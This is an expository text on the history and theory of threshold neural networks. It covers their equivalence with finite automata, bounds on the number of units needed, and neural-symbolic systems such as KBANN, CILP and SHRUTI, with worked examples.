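Later accounts differ on who deserves credit for the equivalence. Kvasnička and Pospíchal attribute both directions to Kleene and the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, and only the loop-free results to the 1943 paper. *Nets with circles and finite-state machines* (2002) describes a chapter in Minsky's 1967 book as well known for establishing the equivalence, but Kleene had proved it in 1951, in terms of events.

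### What no finite network can do

No finite state machine can check, for inputs of every length, whether a string of a's followed by b's has as many b's as a's. Suppose a machine has n states. As it reads n + 1 a's, it must be in the same state after two different numbers of a's, say i and j, because it has only n states. If i b's then follow, the machine ends in the same state in both cases and gives the same answer, but the right answer is "yes" after i a's and "no" after j.

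A network of twenty units has n = 1,048,576 states, so it must fail on some input with at most 1,048,577 a's. Adding one unit doubles the number of states, which raises this bound but does not remove it. If the number of a's has a fixed limit, a large enough network can always answer correctly. A machine that checks whether brackets match faces the same difficulty when they can be nested to any depth, because each opening bracket needs its own closing bracket.

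Kleene's example was the event that N has fired at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on through the square numbers, and at no other steps. Suppose a machine with r states represents this event. Let N follow the pattern up to step s², where 2s is greater than r, and then stay silent. The next pulse is due at step (s + 1)², so the event still holds for the next 2s steps, and the machine must be in a "yes" state at each of them.

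While the input is constant, each state of the machine depends only on the previous state. The machine has fewer than 2s states, so during these steps it must return to an earlier state and then repeat the same cycle of "yes" states. When the pulse fails to arrive at step (s + 1)², the event no longer holds, but the machine is still in a "yes" state.

A simple computer program with unlimited memory can recognise the pattern of squares, so the limit comes from the fixed number of states. Kleene remarked that a Turing machine is not a finite automaton, because the amount of tape it will use is not fixed in advance. One could instead regard the machine as a finite automaton that stores information in its surroundings and reads it back.

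### Rabin and Scott's machines without neurons

Kleene's second theorem no longer depended on neurons, but he kept the separate parts in his definition because he wanted to apply the theory to networks. Michael Rabin and Dana Scott dropped these parts in *Finite Automata and Their Decision Problems* (1959), having done most of the work at IBM in the summer of 1957. They considered Turing machines too general a model of real computers, since nobody can say in advance how much tape even a simple calculation will need. They named McCulloch and Pitts's networks as one of the first of many equivalent definitions of a finite automaton, and Kleene's theorem as a particular influence.

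Their definition has four parts: a finite set of states, a table of moves, a starting state, and a set of final states. The machine reads a string of symbols one at a time, and the answer is "yes" if it ends in a final state. They were "not concerned with how the machine is built but with what it can do". In this form, the detector of two successive pulses has the states 00, 10 and 11, starts in 00, and has 11 as its only final state. The description no longer includes the units A and B, and the three states could equally be named "none", "one" and "two".

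This change removes the timing problems from Kleene's first proof, because the answer is available as soon as the input ends. Rabin and Scott simplified the proof further with nondeterministic automata, which may have several next states for the same state and symbol. Such a machine accepts a string if at least one series of choices ends in a final state. For "F, then E", whenever the machine has completed F, it may continue with F or begin E. A deterministic machine can accept the same strings by tracking the set of states the nondeterministic one could be in. If the nondeterministic machine has n states, there are at most 2ⁿ such sets.

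Rabin and Scott also gave a procedure for deciding whether two machines accept the same strings, although they noted that much of it was already evident from earlier work. If the machines differ, they differ on some string shorter than the product of their numbers of states, so testing all strings below that length is enough. This settles the question Kleene had left open, since one can turn any two of his expressions into machines and compare those. The procedure also applies to networks. A network of three units has eight joint states, so two such networks with the same inputs, fixed starting states and one output unit each have the same input-output behaviour if they agree on every input of up to 63 steps.

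## From a finite state machine to a network

Kleene's proof turns a finite state machine into a network through a regular expression, but one can also build the network directly from the machine's transition table. Bader and Hitzler illustrate this in *Dimensions of Neural-symbolic Integration* with a small Moore machine that has two states, q₀ and q₁, and reads two symbols, a and b. Reading a leaves the state unchanged, and reading b switches it.

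| Present state | Output | Next state after a | Next state after b |
|---|---|---|---|
| q₀ | 1 | q₀ | q₁ |
| q₁ | 0 | q₁ | q₀ |

If the machine starts in q₀ and reads the word abba, it passes through q₀, q₀, q₁, q₀ and q₀. Its outputs are 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1, including the output it gives before reading the first symbol.

### An AND unit for every entry in the table

The network has one input for each symbol and one unit for each state, named here after the symbols and states themselves. It also has an AND unit for each combination of state and symbol, with weights of 1 and a threshold of 2:

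q₀a(t+1) ↔ q₀(t) AND a(t)

q₀b(t+1) ↔ q₀(t) AND b(t)

q₁a(t+1) ↔ q₁(t) AND a(t)

q₁b(t+1) ↔ q₁(t) AND b(t)

Each state unit is an OR unit with threshold 1. Its inputs are the AND units for the moves that lead to its state. The machine reaches q₁, for example, by reading an a in q₁ or a b in q₀.

q₀(t+1) ↔ q₀a(t) OR q₁b(t)

q₁(t+1) ↔ q₁a(t) OR q₀b(t)

Two output units complete the network. Unit "1" repeats q₀ one step later, and unit "0" repeats q₁. Bader and Hitzler draw each state unit twice, once in an input layer and once in a state layer, but one copy is enough.

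Suppose that q₀ fires at step 0 and that the symbols of abba arrive at steps 0, 2, 4 and 6.

| Time step | Symbol | State unit firing | AND unit firing | Output unit firing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a | q₀ | – | – |
| 1 | – | – | q₀a | "1" |
| 2 | b | q₀ | – | – |
| 3 | – | – | q₀b | "1" |
| 4 | b | q₁ | – | – |
| 5 | – | – | q₁b | "0" |
| 6 | a | q₀ | – | – |
| 7 | – | – | q₀a | "1" |
| 8 | – | q₀ | – | – |
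| 9 | – | – | – | "1" |

The outputs are 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, the same as the machine's. To see that the network and the machine agree on every word, suppose that only the correct state unit is firing when a symbol arrives. Then exactly one AND unit receives both its inputs, and it excites only the unit for the machine's next state, so two steps later that is the only state unit firing. The argument works for any number of states and symbols. The network for a machine with m states and k symbols needs mk AND units, m state units and one unit for each output symbol.

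No unit in this network needs inhibition. If 1 stands for q₁ and for the symbol b, the next state is the exclusive or of the present state and the input, and units without inhibition cannot compute exclusive or. But this network has separate inputs for a and b, so a signal on the a input means "not b", and the units can compute the next state without inhibition. All the thresholds are positive, so the 1943 rules allow the network.

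### Timing and the starting state

A symbol takes one step to affect the AND units and another to affect the state units, so symbols must arrive exactly two steps apart. If abba arrives at steps 0 to 3 instead, no state unit fires at steps 1 and 3, so the symbols arriving then have no effect. The network reads only the first a and the second b. At step 4 it is in q₁, although the machine would be in q₀ after reading abba.

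Too long a gap between symbols does more damage, because the network holds the machine's state only as an impulse going round a loop. If no symbol is present when the impulse reaches the AND units, the network's activity stops permanently. One remedy is to treat a pause as another symbol that leaves the state unchanged, which requires one more AND unit per state. The network in *State dependent computation using coupled recurrent networks* (2008) instead maintains the state between inputs with groups of units that excite one another. Constant inhibition keeps the units for transitions inactive until a symbol arrives.

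Kvasnička and Pospíchal build a network for another two-state machine by feeding the output of a circuit that computes the next state back into its input. The circuit has two layers, and under their update rule each unit takes one step, so computing the next state takes two steps and the inputs must be spaced to match. They do not mention this spacing.

The connections do not determine which state the machine starts in. If q₁ were active at step 0 instead of q₀, the same network would output 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 for abba, and every value would be wrong. If no state unit were active, no AND unit could ever fire. If both were active, both would stay active whatever the input, and the two output units would contradict each other. Something outside the network therefore has to activate exactly one state unit at the start. An additional input that triggers a circuit like Kleene's can do this.

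### One step per symbol

The state units only pass on what the AND units have detected. One can leave them out and connect the AND units to one another. The machine is in q₀ just after q₀a or q₁b has fired, and in q₁ just after q₁a or q₀b has fired, so the new conditions are

q₀a(t+1) ↔ [q₀a(t) OR q₁b(t)] AND a(t)

q₀b(t+1) ↔ [q₀a(t) OR q₁b(t)] AND b(t)

q₁a(t+1) ↔ [q₁a(t) OR q₀b(t)] AND a(t)

q₁b(t+1) ↔ [q₁a(t) OR q₀b(t)] AND b(t)

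One threshold unit with three weights of 1 and a threshold of 2 can check each condition. It would also fire if both units in the brackets were active and the symbol were absent, but this can't happen because only one of the four units fires at a time. A single output unit computes "q₀a or q₁b", firing for 1 and staying silent for 0. To start the machine in q₀, either q₀a or q₁b has to be active at step 0, and this example uses q₀a.

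| Time step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | a | b | b | a | – | – |
| Unit firing | q₀a | q₀a | q₀b | q₁b | q₀a | – |
| Output | – | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Marvin Minsky used this idea in his 1967 book *Computation: Finite and Infinite Machines*. As Forcada (2002) describes in *Neural Networks: Automata and Formal Models of Computation*, Minsky's network has one unit for each combination of state and input symbol and one for each output symbol. This design suits the Mealy machines he worked with, because their output depends on both the present state and the present input, and each state-symbol unit identifies both. Horne and Hush, in *Bounds on the complexity of recurrent neural network implementations of finite state machines*, add that all the network's weights are 1 or 2. Minsky concluded that for every finite state machine, there is a neural network that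 simulates it.

The lecture notes *Neuromata* (2016) describe a version by Noga Alon, A. K. Dewdney and Teunis Ott for machines that read 0s and 1s from a single input. The input excites the units for symbol 1, which have threshold 2, and inhibits the units for symbol 0, which have threshold 1. A machine with m states needs 2m units plus an output unit.

One unit per state would not be enough to handle a symbol in every step. In the example, unit q₁ would have to fire after "q₁ and a" and after "q₀ and b", but not after "q₀ and a" or "q₁ and b". As with exclusive or, this is impossible because both pairs of cases involve the same four weights, so the weighted sums in each pair add up to the same total. Forcada reports a more general 1994 result by Goudreau and colleagues, which shows that some machines need more than one unit for some of their states if the network has a single layer, though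 not always one for every symbol.

### How many units a machine needs

For 1,000 states and two input symbols, Minsky's construction uses 2,000 units, not counting outputs. Ten units can form 1,024 patterns, enough to give each state its own. In general, log₂ m units, rounded up, can represent m states. The difficulty is computing the next pattern. Each of its digits can be any logical function of eleven binary inputs, ten for the current state and one for the input symbol, and a single threshold unit can compute only a tiny share of those functions.

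Some finite state machines have very small equivalent networks. A row of twenty units, each repeating its input one step later, reproduces the original input after twenty steps. A finite state machine that does the same needs 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 states to remember the last twenty inputs, and Minsky's construction would turn it into a network of more than two million units. *On Efficiently Representing Regular Languages as RNNs* (2024) mentions a less obvious case with exponential savings, strings of matching brackets nested to a limited depth.

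Building the network from a regular expression can also reduce the number of units. *Neuromata* describes a network with an input, a start unit, an output unit and one unit for each 0 or 1 written in the expression. Several of these symbol units can fire at once, so the network follows every possible reading of the input, like one of Rabin and Scott's nondeterministic automata. Together they could reach a threshold of 2 without the input. To prevent this, a unit for the symbol 1 that has d connections from other units gives the input a weight of d and has a threshold of d + 1. Recognizing sequences whose twentieth symbol from the end is 1 takes 41 of these symbol units, while the smallest deterministic machine for the same task has over a million states.

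Alon, Dewdney and Ott (1991), in *Efficient Simulation of Finite Automata by Neural Nets*, proved bounds on the number of units needed, in the worst case, to simulate a machine with m states. For large m, and ignoring constant factors, this number is at least (m log m)^(1/3) and at most m^(3/4).

A counting argument gives the lower bound on the number of units. Horne and Hush count at least (2m)^m different m-state machines with binary inputs and outputs. A threshold unit with K inputs can compute at most 2^(K²) functions, so a network of K units, each connected to all the others, can behave in at most about 2^(K³) ways. Such networks can implement all the machines only if K³ is at least about m log m.

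The upper bound comes from a way of naming states with fewer units, which *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) traces to work by Dewdney in 1977. The method places the m states in a square grid and names each by its row and column, which takes 2√m units. For each symbol and each row or column, the network must recognise the set of current states from which that symbol leads there. Each set is a pattern of squares in the grid. Dewdney divided the patterns into pieces that a pair of threshold units can detect, and joined the pieces with ORs. A pattern of p squares needs at most about 2√p pieces. Each symbol has 2√m patterns, which average about √m squares, so the total number of units grows as m^(3/4). The constant factor is around ten, so the method is sure to save units only for machines with thousands of states.

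In 1995 Piotr Indyk reduced the number of neurons needed for a machine with m states to about √m. He identified each state by four numbers instead of two and used a different kind of piece. He also proved that the states can always be numbered so that few pieces are needed. These smaller networks are slower, because detecting the pieces, joining them and checking the symbol each take at least one step.

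Horne and Hush also reached √m, by a different method. They gave each state a binary name of about log₂ m digits and treated the machine's table as a logical function from the present name and input to the next name and output. They then used a 1973 theorem by Oleg Lupanov to build this function from threshold units, and fed the new name back in as the present name. Only this feedback takes time in their model, whereas every layer of a McCulloch-Pitts network takes a time step, so the inputs to such a network would have to be spaced further apart.

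Whether √m is the best possible depends on the weights. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* presents Indyk's bound as optimal for binary inputs without conditions, but according to *Neuromata*, the matching lower bound assumes that no weight exceeds some fixed power of the number of units. Restrictions matter in the same kind of counting because they reduce the number of ways to set up each unit.

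| Restriction | Rough number of settings for one of K units | At least | At most |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2^(K²) | (m log m)^(1/3) | √m |
| No weight above a fixed power of K | 2^(cK log K), for some constant c | √m | √m |
| Weights and thresholds of 1 or −1 | 2^K | √(m log m) | √(m log m) |
| Two inputs per unit | 7K² | m | m |

For unrestricted weights, these results leave a gap between the lower and upper bounds. For a million states, the bounds are about 270 and 1,000 units, ignoring constant factors. Horne and Hush could close the gap only by assuming that the network feeds back a binary name for each state, of minimum length, and they left open whether longer names would allow smaller networks. Their lower bounds for restricted weights and connections rest on the same assumption, though Alon and colleagues had already proved these bounds for fully connected networks.

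Restricting the weights to 1 and −1 multiplies the number of units by √(log m), which Horne and Hush point out is only eight for a machine with 18 billion billion states. Restricting the number of connections increases the number of units far more. With two inputs per unit, it has to grow in proportion to m, as in Minsky's construction. Alon and colleagues regarded limits of this kind as almost unavoidable in practice, because without them a single neuron might amount to a complicated network.

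For machines with many symbols, *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* gives a tighter upper bound. Indyk's construction takes about k√m units for m states and k symbols, and the newer one takes about √(km) log k. With a million states and a thousand symbols, that is roughly 300,000 units instead of a million, again ignoring constant factors. The newer method first splits each state according to the symbol the machine has just read. At most one symbol then leads from any state to any other, which allows short binary codes for the symbols.

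The savings in units disappear if the network must also reproduce the machine's probabilities. A machine that generates text may have a different probability distribution over the next symbol in each state. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* shows that a network computing these distributions from a shared set of output weights can need a number of units proportional to m.

### What equivalent behaviour leaves open

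Comparing the input-output behaviour of a network and a machine requires fixing a code for the symbols, a delay and a starting state. Equivalence then means that their behaviour matches on input words of every length. A proof that the machine in the example outputs 1 exactly when the number of b's so far is even therefore also applies to every equivalent network.

A much smaller network can also implement the example machine. It has a single input, b, and treats the absence of b as an a. Two units, C with threshold 1 and D with threshold 2, receive the same sum, C(t) − D(t) + b(t). The difference C − D is 0 in state q₀ and 1 in state q₁, and each b switches it between these values. An output unit with weights −1 from C and 1 from D and threshold 0 fires in q₀, although the 1943 rules would not allow a threshold of 0. For abba, the values of C and D are successively 00, 00, 10, 11 and 00,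 and the outputs are again 1, 1, 0, 1, 1.

| | With state units | Minsky's method | With C and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units, including outputs | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Steps per symbol | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Activity that represents q₀ | q₀ fires | q₀a or q₁b fires | C and D both fire or are both silent |
| Effect of a missing symbol | Permanent silence | Permanent silence | None |

For permitted inputs, the three networks produce the same outputs except for their timing. The last row does not contradict this, because the machine's table has no entry for a missing symbol, so equivalence requires nothing there. Forcada's conditions for a network to behave as a given machine are stricter because they also apply to the network's internal states. Each machine state must correspond to its own set of network states, and every transition must lead from the set for the current machine state to the set for the next.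 The network with C and D also meets these conditions, with two patterns for q₀, so even they do not require a separate unit for each state.

Kvasnička and Pospíchal infer from the equivalence that symbolic and neural approaches to the study of the mind are "mutually equivalent". This does not follow, because researchers who study a mind want to know how it produces its behaviour, and equivalent systems can produce the same behaviour in different ways.

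The two networks can also behave differently when a unit fails. If the active unit in Minsky's version misses one impulse, the whole network stops firing, and an observer can see that something is wrong. If C misses an impulse in state q₁, the other network moves to q₀ and from then on gives the wrong answer at every step, with no outward sign of a fault.

Extra units can prevent both failures. Three copies replace each of Minsky's four units, and each copy receives a connection of weight 1 from every copy of the units that excited the original. The symbol has a weight of 3, and each copy has a threshold of 5. Normally three copies fire together, and the symbol brings the sum to 6. If one copy fails to fire, the sum is still 5, and all three copies of the next unit fire. If one copy fires by mistake, it and the symbol add up to only 4, too little to activate a wrong unit. Without the symbol,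 the mistaken copy and three correct ones also add up to 4, too little to activate the right unit. The network therefore corrects one error among its twelve copies at every step. When nothing fails, it has the same input-output behaviour as the original four units.

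## Logic programs as threshold networks

A logic program is a set of if-then rules for deriving facts. In 1994 the computer scientists Steffen Hölldobler and Yvonne Kalinke showed how to run such a program on threshold units. Their circuit follows the same plan as the network for a finite state machine, with AND units that check conditions and OR units that collect the results. Bader and Hitzler call it "close in spirit" to the 1943 paper and illustrate it with a program of five rules:

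- a
- b if a
- c if a and b
- d if e
- e if d

The letters stand for statements, which logicians call atoms. The first rule has no conditions, so a is simply a fact.

Hölldobler and Kalinke built a network that computes the program's consequence operator. Given a set of atoms, this operator returns the conclusion of every rule whose conditions all belong to the set. From {a, b} it returns {a, b, c}. From {d} it returns {a, e}, because a is a fact and e follows from d. It does not return d, because the only rule for d needs e, which is not in the set.

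### One hidden unit per rule

The network has three layers. The input and output layers each contain one unit per atom, and the hidden layer between them contains one unit per rule. The network for the example has fifteen units. Each hidden unit is an AND unit for the conditions of its rule, and each output unit is an OR unit for the rules that have its atom as their conclusion.

All the weights can be 1. The threshold of each hidden unit is then the number of conditions in its rule, so the unit for the fact a has threshold 0 and always fires. The 1943 rules forbid this, but a constantly active input has the same effect. Rules can also contain negated conditions, and in a logic program "not q" means only that q is missing from the current set.

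Hölldobler and Kalinke connected each output unit back to the input unit for the same atom so that the network applies the operator repeatedly. Each application takes three time steps, the time a signal needs to go round the three layers. The results depend on which input units are active at the start.

| Rounds | All silent at first | Only d active at first | d and e active at first |
|---|---|---|---|
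| 0 | – | d | d, e |
| 1 | a | a, e | a, d, e |
| 2 | a, b | a, b, d | a, b, d, e |
| 3 | a, b, c | a, b, c, e | a, b, c, d, e |
| 4 | a, b, c | a, b, c, d | a, b, c, d, e |
| 5 | a, b, c | a, b, c, e | a, b, c, d, e |

If no atoms are active at the start, the network settles on {a, b, c}, the set of all atoms provable from the rules. If only d is active, it also derives a, b and c, but alternates between d and e forever. If d and e are both active, each keeps the other active, and the network settles on all five atoms. The program has two fixed points, {a, b, c} and {a, b, c, d, e}, which are sets that the operator returns unchanged. In the larger one, d and e are derived only from each other.

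Like any finite network without outside input, this one must eventually repeat a state, so for every program it either settles into a fixed state or cycles.

### Which programs settle

A program without negation always settles if every input unit is inactive at first. The first round starts from the empty set, so it can only add atoms. Adding atoms never stops a rule from applying, so each later round keeps the atoms from the previous round and may add more. With n atoms, the additions end after at most n rounds.

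Negation removes this guarantee. The program whose only rule is "p if not p" derives p when p is absent and does not derive it when p is present, so it has no fixed point.

A different condition, acyclicity, guarantees that the network settles from every starting set. A program is acyclic if one can give each atom a whole-number level such that, in every rule, the conclusion has a higher level than each condition. The first three rules of the example form an acyclic program, with a on level 1, b on level 2 and c on level 3. The last two rules violate this requirement, because d would have to be above e and e above d.

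In an acyclic program, atoms on the lowest level depend on no other atoms, so they are correct after one round whatever the starting set. Atoms on the next level depend only on those, so they are correct after two rounds, and so on. Bader, Hitzler and Hölldobler (2007), in *Connectionist Model Generation*, express this using a distance between sets, which is 2⁻ⁿ if the sets first disagree on level n. One round moves the first disagreement up by at least one level and so at least halves the distance. Banach's fixed-point theorem then implies that there is exactly one fixed point and that repeated rounds converge to it from any starting set. This version of the argument also covers programs with infinitely many atoms.

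The network for an acyclic program recovers from temporary faults without spare units. If a unit misses an impulse, the effect is the same as starting from a different set, and the network returns to the fixed point, which depends only on the rules. The networks for finite state machines lack this property because they have to store information about past inputs.

Hölldobler and Kalinke proved that acyclic programs converge, but a program need not be acyclic to converge. For example, a program consisting of the fact a and the rule "a if a" is not acyclic, yet it reaches {a} in one round from any start. All programs in the class that logicians call acceptable also converge.

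### Why the hidden layer is necessary

In the five-rule example, each atom has only one rule, so the input units could excite the output units directly. The difficulty comes when an atom has several rules. Hitzler, Hölldobler and Seda, in *Logic Programs and Connectionist Networks*, consider this program:

- A if B
- A if C and D
- A if E and F

Without a hidden layer, a single threshold unit would have to fire when only C and D are active and when only E and F are, but not when only C and E are or when only D and F are. This is impossible for the same reason as exclusive or, since the two cases where the unit must fire have the same total weight as the two where it must not.

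Hitzler and colleagues reach the right conclusion, but their proof contains a faulty step. They average the weight of B with the weights of the other inputs, as if B and C were interchangeable, although B is sufficient for A and C is not. The same step would show that no single unit can compute "B or (C and D)", although one can. The conclusion is still stronger than the usual argument from exclusive or, because a program needs negation to express exclusive or and this program has none.

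### Making the units smooth

For most practical problems, the available rules are incomplete or partly wrong, and a network built from them has the same faults. Researchers therefore wanted to correct such networks with examples. The standard training method, backpropagation, calculates how a small change in each weight would change the network's error, then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce that error. This does not work with threshold units, because a small change in a weight usually has no effect on the output and occasionally makes it jump between 0 and 1.

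The solution was to replace the threshold with a smooth curve. If s is the weighted sum and θ the threshold, the output becomes

1 / (1 + e^−(s − θ))

The sigmoid unit's output is close to 0 when the weighted sum s is far below the threshold θ, exactly ½ when they are equal, and close to 1 when s is far above θ. The unit needs fairly large weights to imitate an AND unit. With three conditions, each with weight 1, and a threshold of 2.5, the output is 0.62 if all the conditions hold and 0.38 if one fails. Multiplying the weights and the threshold by 4 changes these outputs to 0.88 and 0.12.

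KBANN (Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks) translates rules into units using a weight of 4, or −4 for a negated condition. A rule with P plain conditions has a threshold of 4(P − ½), and an OR unit has a threshold of 2. Towell and Shavlik (1994), in *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*, credit McCulloch and Pitts and Kleene with the translation of rules into units, and regard the training of the resulting networks as their own contribution.

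These settings fail if a conclusion has too many rules. If five rules have the same conclusion and each falls short by one condition, each rule's unit still outputs 0.12, contributing about 0.48 to the OR unit. Together they contribute about 2.4, which exceeds the threshold, so the OR unit's output rises above ½ although no rule applies. Larger weights reduce these unwanted contributions but make training harder, because they push the outputs onto the flat ends of the curve, where small changes again have little effect. Towell and Shavlik found that even with a weight of 4, backpropagation barely corrected wrong outputs that were close to 0 or 1. They changed the measure of error so that such outputs produced larger corrections.

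### KBANN: correcting rules about DNA

*Neural-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning* (Besold, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, 2017) describes a cycle of four steps: translate symbolic knowledge into a network, train the network on examples, run it, and extract symbolic knowledge from it. KBANN was an early system that covered the whole cycle.

KBANN first rewrites the rules. If a conclusion has several rules, it gives each rule with more than one condition its own intermediate statement. This prevents the mixing of conditions that made the single unit for A fail. KBANN then creates a unit for each statement and sets the weights and thresholds. At this stage, the network classifies every example as the rules do.

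The remaining steps prepare the network for training. KBANN adds inputs for features that an expert thinks relevant but the rules do not mention, and more hidden units if the user asks for them. It then connects neighbouring layers with links of weight zero and changes every weight by a small random amount. Training can strengthen the new links if that helps the network fit the examples.

KBANN requires acyclic rules, so it does not need feedback. Each chain of rules becomes a chain of layers, and one pass reaches all the conclusions. Hölldobler and Kalinke's network, by contrast, always has three layers and needs one pass for each rule in the chain.

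Towell and Shavlik tested KBANN on promoters, short stretches of DNA that come before genes. They used 53 promoters and 53 other sequences, each 57 letters long, and gave the network four input units for each letter. Fourteen rules from the biological literature described what a promoter should look like. The rules were so strict that they rejected all 106 sequences, classifying half of them correctly but identifying no promoters.

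In one comparison, the researchers set aside 26 sequences for testing and used backpropagation to train both KBANN and an ordinary network on increasing numbers of the other 80. The ordinary network had one hidden layer and random initial weights. KBANN's error rate was about 20 percentage points lower with few training examples and about four points lower with all 80. KBANN needed about 15 examples to come within five points of its final error rate, while the ordinary network needed more than 50. The rules had classified no promoter correctly, but they had evidently still identified useful parts of the sequence.

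On a larger set of 3,190 sequences, the task was to find the boundaries between the parts of a gene that a cell keeps and the parts it cuts out. KBANN again did better than the ordinary network with little data, but it did two points worse with the largest training set. Towell and Shavlik suggest that the sparse initial rules may have kept the network from reaching a better solution. Their results support inserting rules when examples are scarce, as was common in biology at the time, but not as a general improvement on training.

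### CILP: diagnosing faults in a power plant

CILP, the Connectionist Inductive Learning and Logic Programming system, combines KBANN's training with Hölldobler and Kalinke's three-layer network with feedback. *The connectionist inductive learning and logic programming system* (Garcez and Zaverucha, 1999) is the main paper on it. An earlier paper by d'Avila Garcez, Zaverucha and da Silva, *Applying the Connectionist Inductive Learning and Logic Programming System to Power System Diagnosis*, sets out the translation from logic program to network step by step.

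The program "A if B and C and not D; A if E and F; B" becomes a network with one hidden unit for each rule. Connections from plain conditions have weight W and those from negated conditions have weight −W, where W is a positive number. Both rules for A have two plain conditions, so their hidden units have a threshold of 1.5W. The hidden unit for the fact B has a threshold of 0.5W and a constantly active input. The output units also have a threshold of 0.5W.

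d'Avila Garcez and colleagues state that for every propositional program some W makes the smooth network compute the consequence operator. As Bader and colleagues note, this removes KBANN's limits on the number of conditions in a rule and the number of rules with the same conclusion. With feedback, the network for an acceptable program settles on the program's only fixed point. This guarantee applies to the rules as inserted. Training can strengthen a connection between any input and any output, so it can also create circular dependencies like the one between d and e.

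The test case was a simplified power plant with two generators, two transformers and two transmission lines. Each line had six alarms and each transformer three. A short circuit close to the plant on line 1, for example, should set off three alarms: one for the open breaker, one for excess current and one for a nearby fault. But alarms sometimes fail, and a strict AND unit with three conditions does not activate if one is missing. Training had to relax the rules enough to allow for missing alarms.

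Each of the 162 test patterns lacked one of the characteristic alarms; 92 had a single fault and 70 had several at once. CILP diagnosed 97 per cent correctly, or about 157. Its error fell faster during training than that of an ordinary network without inserted rules. The paper reports no diagnostic accuracy for the ordinary network, so the experiment is evidence of quicker training but not of better diagnosis. The researchers called the results preliminary and had not yet extracted rules from the trained network.

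### Getting the rules back

After training, the weights are no longer multiples of 4 or W, and one cannot read the rules directly from them. An obvious way to extract the rules is to find every combination of inputs sufficient to activate a unit and write each combination as a rule, much as McCulloch and Pitts described their neurons.

A unit that fires when at least 10 of its 20 inputs are active needs 184,756 separate rules, one for each combination of 10 inputs. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, had to limit their search for rules and still got about 300 for each of their DNA problems. They therefore allowed rules of the form "if at least M of these N conditions hold", which exactly describe a threshold unit with equal weights.

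Suppose that training leaves a unit with a threshold of 10.9 and five inputs:

| Input | p | q | r | s | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 6.1 | 6.0 | 5.9 | 0.1 | −0.1 |

The method groups inputs with similar weights and replaces each weight with the average of its group. This gives p, q and r a weight of 6 and s and t a weight of 0. It then removes groups that cannot affect the result, here s and t. Any two of the remaining inputs add up to 12, which is enough, but one gives only 6. The rule is therefore "at least two of p, q and r". In a real network these changes alter some answers, so the method adjusts the thresholds by further training before extracting the rules.

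Extracting rules from a trained network depends on two assumptions. Every unit must be almost fully on or off, because a rule cannot represent an output of 0.5. Each unit must also still mean what it meant before training. If the unit for "contact" in the promoter network had come to detect something else, the extracted rule would be accurate but misleadingly named. Towell and Shavlik inspected their trained networks and found that units usually kept their meanings. In their tests, the extracted rules were nearly as accurate as the networks, and at least as accurate as rules from methods that corrected the original rules directly. Other researchers extracted finite state machines from trained networks with loops.

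### Rules with variables

Every system so far gives each statement its own unit. But most useful rules contain variables, such as "X can sell Y if X owns Y". Hölldobler and Kalinke's network needs a separate copy of this rule for every combination of person and object, so a thousand of each would require a million hidden units. Training does not spread knowledge between these units, because correcting the unit for Carl and his car leaves the unit for Josephine and her ball unchanged.

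With infinitely many objects, the construction fails altogether. Bader and colleagues use a program about the natural numbers:

- 0 is even
- X + 1 is even if X is odd
- X is odd if X is not even

These three rules produce infinitely many atoms, such as "0 is odd" and "7 is even", and no finite network can have a unit for each. In 1988 the computer scientist John McCarthy complained of the "propositional fixation" of neural networks. The same three researchers, in *The Integration of Connectionism and First-Order Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, named the encoding of rules with variables as one of the main obstacles to combining networks and logic.

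One reply is to include only part of the program. The rules about even and odd numbers are acyclic with levels in the order "0 is even", "0 is odd", "1 is even", "1 is odd" and so on. Each atom depends only on atoms at lower levels, so one can keep the rules for the first 26 atoms and discard the rest. The original construction then produces a network with 26 hidden units that settles on the right answers for the numbers 0 to 12 but gives no answer for 13. One can always build a larger network, but each has a fixed limit, as do the networks that compare the numbers of a's and b's in a string.

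Another reply is to represent a whole set of atoms by one real number instead of using one unit per atom. The nth digit after the point is 1 if the nth atom is in the set and 0 if it is not. The correct set for the example contains "0 is even", "1 is odd", "2 is even" and so on, and its number is 0.10011001…. Bader and colleagues read these digits in base 4, which makes the number about 0.2549. In base 2, 0.1000… and 0.0111… would be the same number, although they stand for different sets.

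The consequence operator now turns one number into another. For an acyclic program this function is continuous, and Ken-ichi Funahashi proved in 1989 that a three-layer network with smooth units can approximate any continuous function on a suitable range to any desired accuracy. Hitzler and Seda (2000), in *A Note on the Relationships between Logic Programs and Neural Networks*, extended the result to every logic program, but in general the approximation is of a weaker kind and may not be close for every set.

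These theorems prove that a suitable network exists but don't provide a way to build it. Bader and colleagues later gave a construction and also trained such networks from examples. They reported that the networks could learn logic programs and kept working when units failed. The standard number format on a computer has about 53 binary digits, enough for only about 26 atoms in base 4, so they spread the atoms over several numbers. Their construction also needs a hidden unit for every possible set of the atoms it covers. For 26 atoms, that means 67 million hidden units, compared with 26 in the finite version of the original method. In theory, the encoding fits an infinite set into a single number, but any actual network handles only finitely many atoms accurately.

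SHRUTI, which Lokendra Shastri and Venkat Ajjanagadde presented in 1993, uses timing to represent variables. A relation has a unit for each of its roles, such as the owner and the thing owned. The units fire rhythmically, and each object has its own moment in the rhythm. If the owner unit fires at the same moment as the unit for Josephine, Josephine is the owner.

Bader and Hitzler give an example with two rules: people can sell what they own, and they own what others have given them. The network also stores the fact that John gave Josephine a book. To ask whether Josephine can sell the book, one makes the seller unit fire in time with the unit for Josephine, and the unit for the thing sold fire in time with the unit for the book. Connections pass these two rhythms to the units for the owner and the thing owned, and then to those for the recipient and the gift. There the rhythms match the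 stored fact, so the answer is yes. The same set of connections for the selling rule works for any person and any object.

This removes the need for a million copies of a rule, but SHRUTI has other limits. It can handle only a few objects at once, because each needs a separate moment in the rhythm. Using the same rule several times in one argument is difficult, and later versions added only basic learning abilities. SHRUTI also has a fixed, finite set of objects and cannot build new ones, as "X + 1" does in the program about numbers. Hitzler and colleagues therefore call it "propositional in nature". In principle, a finite list of rules without variables could replace its rules, though the list might be very long.

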